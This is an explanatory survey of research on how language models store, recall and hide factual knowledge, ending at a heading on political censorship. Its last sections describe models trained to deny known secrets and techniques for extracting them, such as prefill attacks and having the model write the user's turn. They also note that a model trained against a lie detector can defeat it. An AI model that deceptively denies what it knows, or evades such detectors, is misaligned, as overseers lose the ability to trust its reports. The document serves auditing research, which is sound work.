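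There is also evidence that models do not store a fact as a single entry they can recall in either direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested training methods that reduce the reversal curse and found that a method worked only if it made the model predict the entity that normally comes first. The models' activations were consistent with separate entries for the two directions. If ordinary chat models store facts in the same way, they fail some reverse questions because they have not stored the reverse entry.

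The multiple-choice results therefore show that a model has probably stored a fact in at least one direction, but not that it has stored both. Calderon and colleagues count the two directions as one fact, so they class a failure in one direction as a recall failure. The remedy may still depend on whether the model has stored that direction. Training on text in the other order would add a missing direction, while a different prompt might be enough to recall a stored one. A tester could find out how much the options help by asking the forward question about each option separately. If models pass reverse multiple-choice questions only when they can answer these forward questions, their success is no evidence that they have stored the reverse direction separately.

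### How reasoning helps with a single fact

Reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from nine points to two. A model that reasons can list possible answers and check each one, so it can improve on reverse questions without having stored the link in reverse.

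These questions have only one hop, so there is nothing to break into steps. Reasoning might instead help by making replies more varied, which gives the model more chances to reach the right answer. That would produce more occasional successes but not more consistent ones. Calderon and colleagues found that both kinds of success increased in models trained to reason, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In most of the Gemma models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, occasional successes became more common but consistent ones became rarer.

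Reasoning helped the models trained for it recover 40–65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model recall stored facts. The difference could also reflect inference, because a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how this works using three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

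The researchers drew 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are right, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If five of a model's 100 answers to a question are right, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10, the chance that ten answers drawn at random from the 100 include a right one, is about 42%. Pass@k at high $k$ measures whether a model can reach an answer at all, even if it rarely gives it. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, often by more at high $k$. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of $k$. Reasoning did not help more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, but there were too few complex questions for a firm conclusion.

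### Extra computation

Reasoning gives a model more tokens over which to compute, and it also puts new content in front of the model. To separate these effects, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. They then had the model answer again. The table shows how often a single answer was right:

| Before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
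|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated "Let me think." | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

To test whether the model simply works better in reasoning mode, whatever the reasoning contains, the researchers also tried a single "Let me think." This helped less than the long version. The difference must come from the extra length, since neither version contains any information. Filler numbers had a similar effect on Greenblatt's chained questions. On SimpleQA Verified, however, performance improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

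When asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, although it had only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. It also answered correctly with the long filler, but not with the single sentence.

Gekhman and colleagues report that filler never fully matched normal reasoning, and they credit recalled facts with most of the gain. Computation may play a larger role than they suggest when a model gives a single answer, since filler accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement on SimpleQA Verified and more than four-fifths on EntityQuestions. These shares are rough because the figures for normal reasoning leave out 2–4% of the questions. The content of the reasoning may matter more when a model gets many attempts.

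### Related facts

The content of the reasoning also helped. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had mentioned while reasoning and removed any that repeated the question or linked the answer to it. They then gave the model the remaining facts and asked the question again with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. It did better still when the facts took the place of its reasoning, and on EntityQuestions it then did as well as it did with normal reasoning, using far fewer tokens.

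The researchers call this effect factual priming. In one example, they asked the model for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly when they gave it the list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. When they gave it meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king.

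This example is unusually favourable, because a list of the first nine kings almost reduces the question to who came next. The extracted facts could also contain hints, since the filter kept mentions of the answer that did not directly resolve the question. A stricter filter, which removed every fact that mentioned the answer, reduced the benefit. The model still did considerably better than with meaningless text, so these hints can't explain the whole effect.

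A tester who can see only a model's answers can try to find facts it stores but does not recall by asking it to list facts about the subject before asking the question. The tester should check whether the list contains the answer. The tester should also compare the result with the result after filler text of the same length, because extra computation alone could improve the answer.

### False facts in the reasoning

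A model can also recall false facts as it reasons. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each recalled fact with a web search. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared the two kinds of reasoning within each question, using only questions with at least ten examples of each. They plotted accuracy after false facts against accuracy after true ones and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, which suggests that false facts go with lower accuracy even on the same question. If the line passed through zero, 50% accuracy after true facts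 would correspond to about 42% after false ones, a much smaller drop than the overall figures suggest.

Even this comparison does not prove that false facts cause wrong answers. A model that misidentifies the subject from the start might produce both. Inserting false facts into otherwise accurate reasoning would be a more direct test.

Choosing only reasoning with true facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Ordinary users would gain little from this, because anyone who can search the web to check each fact could also look up the answer. The result is more useful to developers, who could reward accurate intermediate facts during training.

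### Training a model to recall

If direct recall is weak because the right answer has a low probability, training could raise that probability. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tried this with reinforcement learning. They told a model to answer factual questions without reasoning and gave it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each question the model wrote several answers, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The researchers removed test questions that asked about any fact in the training set. These are the accuracies before and after training, in percent:

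| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The average relative gain was 27% across all four sets, and about 36% without SimpleQA, where accuracy barely changed. On the other three sets, fine-tuning on the correct answers helped less in every case. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model helped only slightly, because the most common answer is often wrong. The method also worked on a 72-billion-parameter model, raising its accuracy on Natural Questions from 34.6% to 49.6%.

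Yang, Zang and colleagues argue that the training exposed facts the models already held. The test questions covered facts that were not in the training set, so the models could not have learned those answers from the rewards. Training was also more likely to correct a wrong answer if the model could already produce the right one more often. The researchers took test questions that a model had failed under greedy decoding and sampled 128 answers to each from the model before training. Training corrected the greedy answer to about 52% of the questions with 9–16 correct samples and about 84% of those with at least 65.

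Training even corrected 6–13% of the Natural Questions failures where none of the 128 samples was right. The models may already have stored these facts, since 128 samples can easily miss an unlikely answer. On the same question set, the trained models did about as well with one or two answers as the untrained models did with 16 or 32. With 256 answers, the gap was much smaller. If training had taught many new facts, the trained models should have kept a large lead.

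Training only on questions that the model had failed to answer correctly in any of 128 samples produced 83% of the full gain, compared with 31% for an equally large set that it usually answered correctly. During training, the model occasionally gave a right answer to one of the hard questions, and the reward made that answer more likely. The model learned less from the easy questions because nearly all its answers to them earned the same reward. On SimpleQA, right answers may have been too rare for the method to work.

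Some of the measured gain may come from grading. Qwen2.5 72B graded the answers in training and in testing, and the researchers compared 200 of its grades with human ones. Agreement rose from 89% before training to 95% after it, and every error was a right answer that Qwen marked wrong. If the sample is typical, clearer answers reduced these errors by about six percentage points, which could account for a noticeable part of the average gain of ten points on the three sets that improved.

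Better guessing could explain some of the remaining improvement. The reward encourages guessing, as does the test scoring that Kalai and colleagues describe. Guesses can also look like weakly stored facts, since 256 attempts will often include the right answer if only a few answers are plausible. To estimate how much guessing contributes, the researchers could ask the models about events too recent for them to know, both before and after training. Any improvement on these questions could not come from recalling stored facts.

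## Knowledge that shows in activations but not in output

Repeated sampling can bring out an answer that a model is unlikely to give. But some right answers don't appear even in 1,000 samples, although the model's activations distinguish them from wrong ones. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this kind of hidden knowledge and measures it in three open models.

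### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

The definition starts with a fact, such as (France, capital, Paris), and a set of plausible answers to a question about it. A scoring method $S$ uses the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge, according to that method, is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scores higher. For a question $q$,

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big],$$

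where $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. Different names for the right answer count separately, so the model has to prefer both "Paris" and "the city of Paris" to "London". The full score averages over the set $Q$ of all wordings of the question, and a stricter version requires a perfect ranking:

$$K(S) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} K_q(S), \qquad K^*(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K(S) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

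A score is external if it uses only token probabilities, and internal if it also uses activations. A model has hidden knowledge of $n$ facts if some internal score $T$ ranks answers better than every external score in the set $E$, by a margin $\Delta$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_i(T) > \max_{S \in E} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_i(S) + \Delta.$$

In the study, the margin is whatever difference a statistical test finds significant.

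### Who makes the Volvo B58?

The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, it usually answered "BMW". They scored six candidates, of which "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" are right, in three main ways:

- **Answer probability:** the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- **True-or-false judgement:** the probability that the model labels a proposed answer correct when asked to judge it.
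- **Activation classifier:** the output of a small classifier, usually called a probe in the literature, that reads the model's activations after the question and the proposed answer.

| Candidate | Answer probability | True-or-false judgement | Activation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Volvo Buses** | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Volvo** | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
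| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| $K$ | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", but ranks "Volvo Buses" above none, which gives three correct pairs. The true-or-false judgement ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, which gives five. "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count as correct. The classifier ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so all eight pairs are correct.

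$K$ depends only on the order of the scores. The classifier's highest score is only 0.465, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject all six candidates.

### Three models and 1,700 questions

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions. They chose four relations whose answers are hard to guess and easy to grade: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. For each question they took the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and added the reference answer if it was not among them. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the answers.

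The classifier had a higher $K$ than every external score for all three models and all four relations. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best external score. For example, if the external score ranked 50% of pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the classifier ranked 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

The true-or-false judgement was always the best external score. Models can therefore recognise some answers they rarely produce, and this ability accounts for Llama's small gap. The researchers' choice of candidates made the test harder for answer probability. The wrong candidates were answers the model had sampled, but the reference answer was missing from the samples for 64% of questions. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples will usually have a lower probability than those that do. This doesn't directly inflate the reported gap,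 which is measured against the true-or-false judgement.

### Right answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. In 9% of the questions, the classifier still ranked the added reference answer above every wrong candidate. In 7.2% of the questions, no sampled answer was right, the reference answer had a probability below 1%, and the classifier ranked the answers perfectly.

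These answers must be very unlikely, since an answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time. Luck is a poor explanation for the classifier's success. The paper's counts imply more than 200 distinct candidates for an average question about a spouse, so a random ranking would almost never put the right one first.

The classifier was less useful for improving answers. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly, and choosing the sample the classifier scored highest raised this to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%, but that requires an answer key. Gemma, which had the largest gap in $K$, gained only one percentage point from choosing among its own samples. Gains can be small because a classifier that orders most pairs correctly can still rank a wrong answer first.

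### Training the classifier

The researchers needed a classifier that could tell a right answer from a wrong one without learning the test facts itself. They built it in four steps:

1. Find 500 training questions per relation that the model answers correctly under greedy decoding.
2. Use the greedy answer as the right example, and sample at temperature 2 to find a wrong answer to the same question.
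3. Record the model's activations for each question with each answer, and train a linear classifier on every layer. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.
4. Keep the layer that works best on about 200 separate questions.

The classifier is trained on questions the model can answer, with a right and a wrong answer to each. Otherwise, if most right answers came from questions the model knows and most wrong ones from questions it doesn't, the classifier might learn to recognise familiar questions instead of correct answers.

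To prevent leaks, the researchers removed training questions that also appeared in the test. Because marriage is mutual, they also made sure that no one named in a training question about a spouse was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. The same record label or manufacturer could still be the right answer in both sets, so a classifier could learn that some companies are often right, much as the prompt searches described earlier learned common answers from their training facts. But the gap also appears for spouses, where few people are the answer to more than one question.

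The form of the answers could also give the classifier a cue. The right training examples match the reference answers exactly, while the wrong ones come from high-temperature sampling, which can produce odd text. At test time, the added reference answer might stand out because it is neatly written. Adding other neatly written wrong answers, such as the spouses of people in other questions, would test this. If the classifier still ranked the right spouse first, the form of the name could not explain its success.

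### Does the classifier detect the fact?

A classifier can predict that an answer is wrong even when the model doesn't know the right one. For example, the model's activations may show that a question is difficult or its subject unfamiliar. Gekhman and colleagues reply that their measure compares answers to the same question. A general signal of difficulty would affect all the candidates alike and could not rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW".

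*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) shows why comparing answers within a question matters. The researchers trained classifiers to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly, then tried to make the same predictions from a different model's activations. If a classifier can predict Llama's errors from Gemma's activations, much of the signal must come from the question and not from Llama's own memory.

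On full test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage over those of the best other model, possibly because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where two models differed, a model's own activations did better on factual questions for all three models, by about 5%, but gave no advantage in mathematics. Activations therefore seem to contain some information about a model's own factual memory, but question difficulty can hide it or be mistaken for it.

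*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similarly small benefit from using activations. They improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over simple features of the prompt, and made predictions slightly worse for obscure subjects. Both studies weaken claims of hidden knowledge that rest on a classifier's accuracy across different questions. They don't contradict *Inside-Out*, because neither compares several answers to the same question.

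A classifier may also learn a rule that works only on the kind of data it has seen. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a classifier can learn the task itself, and notes that signals of truthfulness in activations have generalised poorly between datasets. The classifier in *Inside-Out* was trained and tested on the same four relations, so its success doesn't show that it would work for others, such as birthplaces or chemical properties.

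### Searching for truth without labels

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced an earlier method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), to find knowledge in activations without an answer key. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) describes CCS and a later criticism of it.

CCS uses pairs of opposing statements, such as one that calls a film review positive and one that calls it negative. A classifier reads the activations for each statement and gives it a probability of being true, $p^+$ or $p^-$. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

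$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one statement has a low probability, which discourages the classifier from giving both 50%. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss is calculated without using the right answer. The hope was that truth would be the most prominent property that satisfied both conditions.

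In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that properties other than truth can make a classifier just as confident and consistent. They added one of two unrelated words, such as "banana" or "shed", to the end of each prompt. A classifier can then be confident and never contradict itself without learning anything about the reviews, by calling the statement that a review is positive true after "banana" and the statement that it is negative true after "shed".

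When Laurito and colleagues repeated this test on Mistral 7B, CCS classifiers averaged 53% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They raised this to 77% by grouping similar activations and rescaling each group separately, compared with 94% for a classifier trained with labels. They acknowledge that their method still can't separate what a model knows from knowledge it simulates, such as the beliefs of a person it imitates.

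*Inside-Out* avoids the problem of the unrelated words by training its classifier on labelled answers. But the tester can label answers only for facts they can check, so the classifier must generalise to help with facts that nobody has labelled.

### Were the external scores strong enough?

The definition requires the classifier to beat every external score, but no study can try them all. Gekhman and colleagues used three: answer probability, a version adjusted for the answer's length, and the true-or-false judgement. They also tried asking models to rate answers in words or numbers, but this worked poorly in early tests. They used only one wording per question, although the definition averages over all possible wordings. A fourth score or a better wording could narrow the gap, so their results are evidence of hidden knowledge rather than proof.

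Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) give a reason for caution in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others had one change that made it invalid. The smallest model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A classifier trained on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly.

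Most of this information was also present in the token probabilities. For each question, the researchers computed the margin

$$m = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}).$$

The model outputs "yes" whenever $m$ is above zero. In the smallest model, $m$ was always above zero, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions. Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 was enough to raise accuracy to 81%. The AUROC figures below give the chance that a valid conclusion scores higher than an invalid one.

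| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the classifier | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with an adjusted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The classifier's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as model size increased. The largest model's written answers were worse than the mid-sized model's, mainly because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no".

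However, a misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because moving a threshold changes which answers a model accepts but not their order, and $K$ measures only the order. The true-or-false judgement in *Inside-Out* also ranks answers the same way a margin between the labels "correct" and "incorrect" would. The study therefore already made the comparison that Villuri and colleagues recommend, and the classifier still did better. The logic problems that Villuri and colleagues used also supply all the premises, so they do not test whether a model can recall a fact.

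Their experiments on free writing raise a more relevant concern. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the activations did. For the four-billion-parameter model, these features scored 0.947 under strict grading, while the classifier scored 0.818. The candidates in *Inside-Out* are short names, which offer fewer such clues than whole sentences, but the same check would show whether neat wording contributed to its results.

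### Would a better prompt bring the answer out?

Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may consist of facts a model can recall only in certain contexts, so the right prompt could bring them out without access to activations. On this view, the model does store the fact, as *Inside-Out* claims, but finding it doesn't require looking inside the network. If such a prompt exists, the answer probabilities it produces are also external scores, so *Inside-Out* underestimated how well the best external score performs.

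The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Calderon and colleagues studied only behaviour, using the WikiProfile facts and mostly different models. But in the logic experiments, adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81.4%, about as much as adjusting the threshold did.

Reasoning may also help models recall facts. It did in *Thinking to Recall*, where Gekhman and colleagues drew one of their two question sets from the same four relations as *Inside-Out*. Less capable models benefited more, which the researchers take as a sign that those models have more hidden knowledge. But they did not train activation classifiers on these models, so the answers that reasoning brought out may not be the ones a classifier would have found.

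A general instruction to reason may do little by itself. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points on two sets of factual questions. The model already reasons before it answers, so the instruction had less to add.

A direct test would be to ask the model again the 7.2% of questions in *Inside-Out* for which the classifier ranked the right answer first but the model never produced it. The tester could reword the questions, give the model solved examples, let it reason before answering, and list related facts first. Right answers that then appeared would support the explanation based on recall. Those that still didn't appear would be better candidates for knowledge that only activations reveal. Models trained to keep a secret would need a separate test,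 because their training discourages them from giving the answer.

### Stable activations and later answers

*Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether activations stay similar when a tester asks for the same fact in another way. Shi, Li and colleagues tested 16 open models on 4,411 facts and mathematical problems, varying the wording, format, context and language to produce 76,766 queries.

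Their main measure, latent state stability or LSS, takes four steps:

1. Record the activations just before the model begins its answer, and average them over all queries of the same type.
2. Remove any shift that the type of query causes for all facts alike, such as the general effect of asking in French.
3. Measure how far the fact's activations remain from those for the original question, and divide by the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind.
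4. Convert the result $d$, averaged over the last quarter of the layers, into a score between 0 and 1: $\text{LSS} = 1/(1 + d)$.

An LSS of 0.5 means that changing the query moved the activations as far as the typical distance between two different facts. Nine of the 16 models scored below 0.5 on factual questions, so the activations for a fact can change a lot even when its meaning doesn't. A second measure, knowledge topology stability (KTS), tests whether facts that are close together under one type of query stay close under another.

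The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form and asked them again using a type of query not used to compute the scores. Qwen2.5 7B was right 83.8% of the time for facts with high LSS and 66.3% for facts with low LSS. For KTS, the figures were 90.1% and 65.8%, but KTS applies to whole groups of facts, so some of that difference may come from some relations being easier than others. When the researchers controlled for model, relation and query type, the remaining movement in activations improved the AUROC for predicting changed answers by only 1.2 points.

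They also copied the last token's activations from the original question into a reworded version. Doing this in the last quarter of the layers restored the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the activations came from a question about another fact of the same kind. The late activations clearly affect the answer, but the answer may already be determined before those layers. If so, copying the activations mostly copies the answer and reveals little about how the model stores the fact.

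Shi and colleagues test how dependable a model is on facts it can already state, whereas *Inside-Out* looks for facts the model fails to state. High stability is therefore not hidden knowledge in the *Inside-Out* sense. Shi and colleagues' score, LSS, doesn't use the right answer, so a wrong answer could score as high as a correct one. To show that activations are necessary for predicting later mistakes, LSS would have to predict them better than checking whether the model's written answers agree across the same queries.

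### Token probabilities are more than answers

*Inside-Out* compares scores computed from a model's activations with "external" scores, which require the probability of any answer the tester chooses, including one the model never writes. An ordinary user doesn't see these probabilities, and *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, classes token probabilities as internal information. A tester who sees only the model's answers therefore has less information than either kind of score in *Inside-Out* uses.

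Such a tester can recover part of it by sampling. If Gemma answered the Volvo question 1,000 times, about 761 replies would be "BMW", 12 would be "Volvo" and one would be "BMW Group". These counts approximate the probabilities of the most likely answers, but neither "Volvo Buses" nor "Stellantis" would appear, so the tester could not rank one above the other.

The true-or-false judgement is easier to approximate because the tester supplies the answer. If the tester repeatedly asked whether "Volvo Buses" is correct, Gemma would say "yes" about 98% of the time, compared with 94% for "BMW". The tester would need nearly 400 repetitions for each candidate to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The tester would also have to think of "Volvo Buses", because Gemma did not suggest it in 1,000 attempts.

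## Knowledge a model has been trained to withhold

Training can also stop a model from stating a fact that it stores and uses. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how much iron she needs each day, and it gives the amount recommended for women although she never mentioned her gender. Its other answers also assume she is a woman. But when she asks whether it knows her gender, it replies that it has no such information. Since its other answers depend on the fact, the denial isn't due to ignorance or a failure of recall. A model can also withhold a fact by misstating it, as when it sometimes describes a political event accurately but usually gives a false account.

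A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model is withholding a fact or hasn't learned it, so a tester studying withholding needs to know beforehand that the model has learned the fact. The simplest way to ensure this is to teach the model the fact. The tester can then train the model to deny it and see which techniques get the model to reveal it.

### Three kinds of secret

The design began with a guessing game. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained models to give hints about a word without ever saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word appeared nowhere in the training conversations, so each model had to infer it from the hints. The same researchers and several others then built three kinds of secret-keeping model for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues,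 2025):

- The Taboo models, based on Gemma 2 9B, give hints about "gold", "moon" or "flag" but do not say the word.
- The hidden-instruction model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question together with an instruction written in Base64, a simple code. It follows the instruction, for example by answering in the style of a telegram, but does not reveal what the instruction says.
- The user-gender models, also based on Gemma 2 9B, answer every user as a woman or every user as a man, but deny knowing the user's gender.

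The researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that required the secret, such as giving hints about a word of the model's choice. The trained models did far better than the original models, and about as well as an original model given the secret in its prompt.

The researchers also mixed in ten times as much ordinary conversation as secret-related training text. In an earlier draft of the study, the Taboo and user-gender models were trained without ordinary conversation. This biased their activations towards the secret, which made techniques that read activations look unrealistically effective on Taboo.

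### How well the techniques worked

The auditor is a smaller language model. It is told what kind of secret to look for and given one question, one reply and whatever a technique has extracted. It then makes one guess at the word or the gender, or five at the instruction. GPT-4 rates how close each guessed instruction is in meaning to the real one, and only the highest rating counts. A random guess at the gender would be right half the time.

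The table shows the auditor's scores, in percent, when the questions were direct requests for the secret. Scores for the instruction are similarity ratings, and the others are the share of guesses that were correct.

| Technique | What the tester needs | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Many examples of secrets being revealed | Text | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
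| High temperature | Text, temperature setting | 1.6 | 23.0 | 59.8 |
| Starting the model's reply | Text, control of the reply's opening | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Having the model write the user's next message | Text, control of the user's turn | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| Adding noise to activations | Activations | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| Next-token predictions from a middle layer | Activations | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
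| Tokens most similar to the activations | Activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Descriptions of active features | Activations | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |

The last row uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

Two text-based techniques extracted the instruction and the gender almost every time, far more often than any method that read activations. Both make the model continue text that the tester has begun. In one, often called a prefill attack, the tester writes the opening words of the model's reply. In the other, the model completes a message from the user. This second technique is based on the idea that training ties secrecy to the assistant's role, so the model may reveal the secret when it writes as the user.

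These techniques can depend heavily on exact wording. In trials on the user-gender models, ten similar openings for the reply scored between 45% and 88%, and the researchers used the best one in the main test. With the hidden instruction, all ten scored at least 98%.

None of the techniques in the table worked on the Taboo word. When a tester wrote the start of the model's reply, the model rarely refused, but it often gave a wrong word, such as "secret". The researchers suspect that training had suppressed the particular English token but not the different tokens that other languages use. To test this, they asked a model for its word in 20 other languages. This did not work by itself, but the success rate rose greatly when they also wrote the start of the reply.

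Techniques that read activations did much better on Taboo when the question asked for a hint. The auditor guessed the word from a single hint 42% of the time, and 84–85% of the time with tokens extracted from the activations. The same kind of information from the original Gemma model made the auditor's guesses worse. A model needs to represent the word to give a hint about it, but it can refuse a direct request without representing it. It therefore helps to record activations while the model is doing something that requires the secret.

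In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) later improved on the activation results by training a second language model to answer questions about the first one's activations. On direct questions, this second model raised the best activation score from 4% to 21% for the Taboo word and from 52% to 59% for the instruction. It matched or beat the best text technique on two of the three secrets. The exception must be the instruction, where 59% is far below the text technique's 97%.

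### What "black-box" includes

Cywiński and colleagues call the text techniques black-box because the tester only supplies tokens and samples more. Their definition includes techniques that require more access than sending questions and reading answers. Many commercial interfaces accept only complete user messages, so a tester cannot write the start of the model's reply or have the model continue the user's message. Some do let the tester start the reply, and Greenblatt did this with Gemini 3 Pro in the tests of chained questions described earlier.

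Without those two options, the best text-only scores on direct questions fall to 2% for the word, 23% for the instruction and 60% for the gender. Even these scores come from sampling at high temperature, which some commercial models do not support. The researchers attribute most of the small improvement from high temperature to less coherent replies that sometimes gave the secret away, for example with gendered emojis.

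These figures probably understate what a patient tester could do with ordinary access. The auditor was a small model that saw only one exchange, but a person could hold a long conversation and ask for several hints. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a capable tester might find the secrets this way without special techniques.

Other features of the design may make the secrets too easy to extract. A single word or one of two genders is much simpler than most knowledge a developer might want a model to withhold. Each secret also comes from a single round of fine-tuning, while commercial models go through several stages of training. Secrets that arise in those stages may be spread more widely through the network and harder to read from activations.

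A later design in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) plants made-up 16-character secrets, which an auditor could hardly guess by chance, and adds training against progressively more kinds of request.

### Hidden or missing?

An auditor who knows that a model is withholding a fact can keep trying until something works, but in most real tests nobody knows whether the model has the fact at all. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) tried to distinguish withholding a fact from not having it, using multiple-choice questions. Dingeto trained a classifier on the model's activations to separate right options from wrong ones on questions the model could answer. On new questions, the classifier picked the option whose activations looked most like those of a right answer.

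Eight models were told to contradict what they knew. The classifier still found the right option 70–87% of the time, compared with 28–40% on questions the models couldn't answer and 25% by chance. When developers had instead used training to remove the knowledge, the classifier's accuracy fell to about the same level as on questions the models couldn't answer.

Dingeto also tested three models that concealed answers because of training or other changes. A detector that used activations separated hidden answers from missing ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.89, while one that used only text scored 0.52 to 0.66. A serious weakness of the method is that a model trained specifically to evade the detector can defeat it.

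### Models that censor political topics

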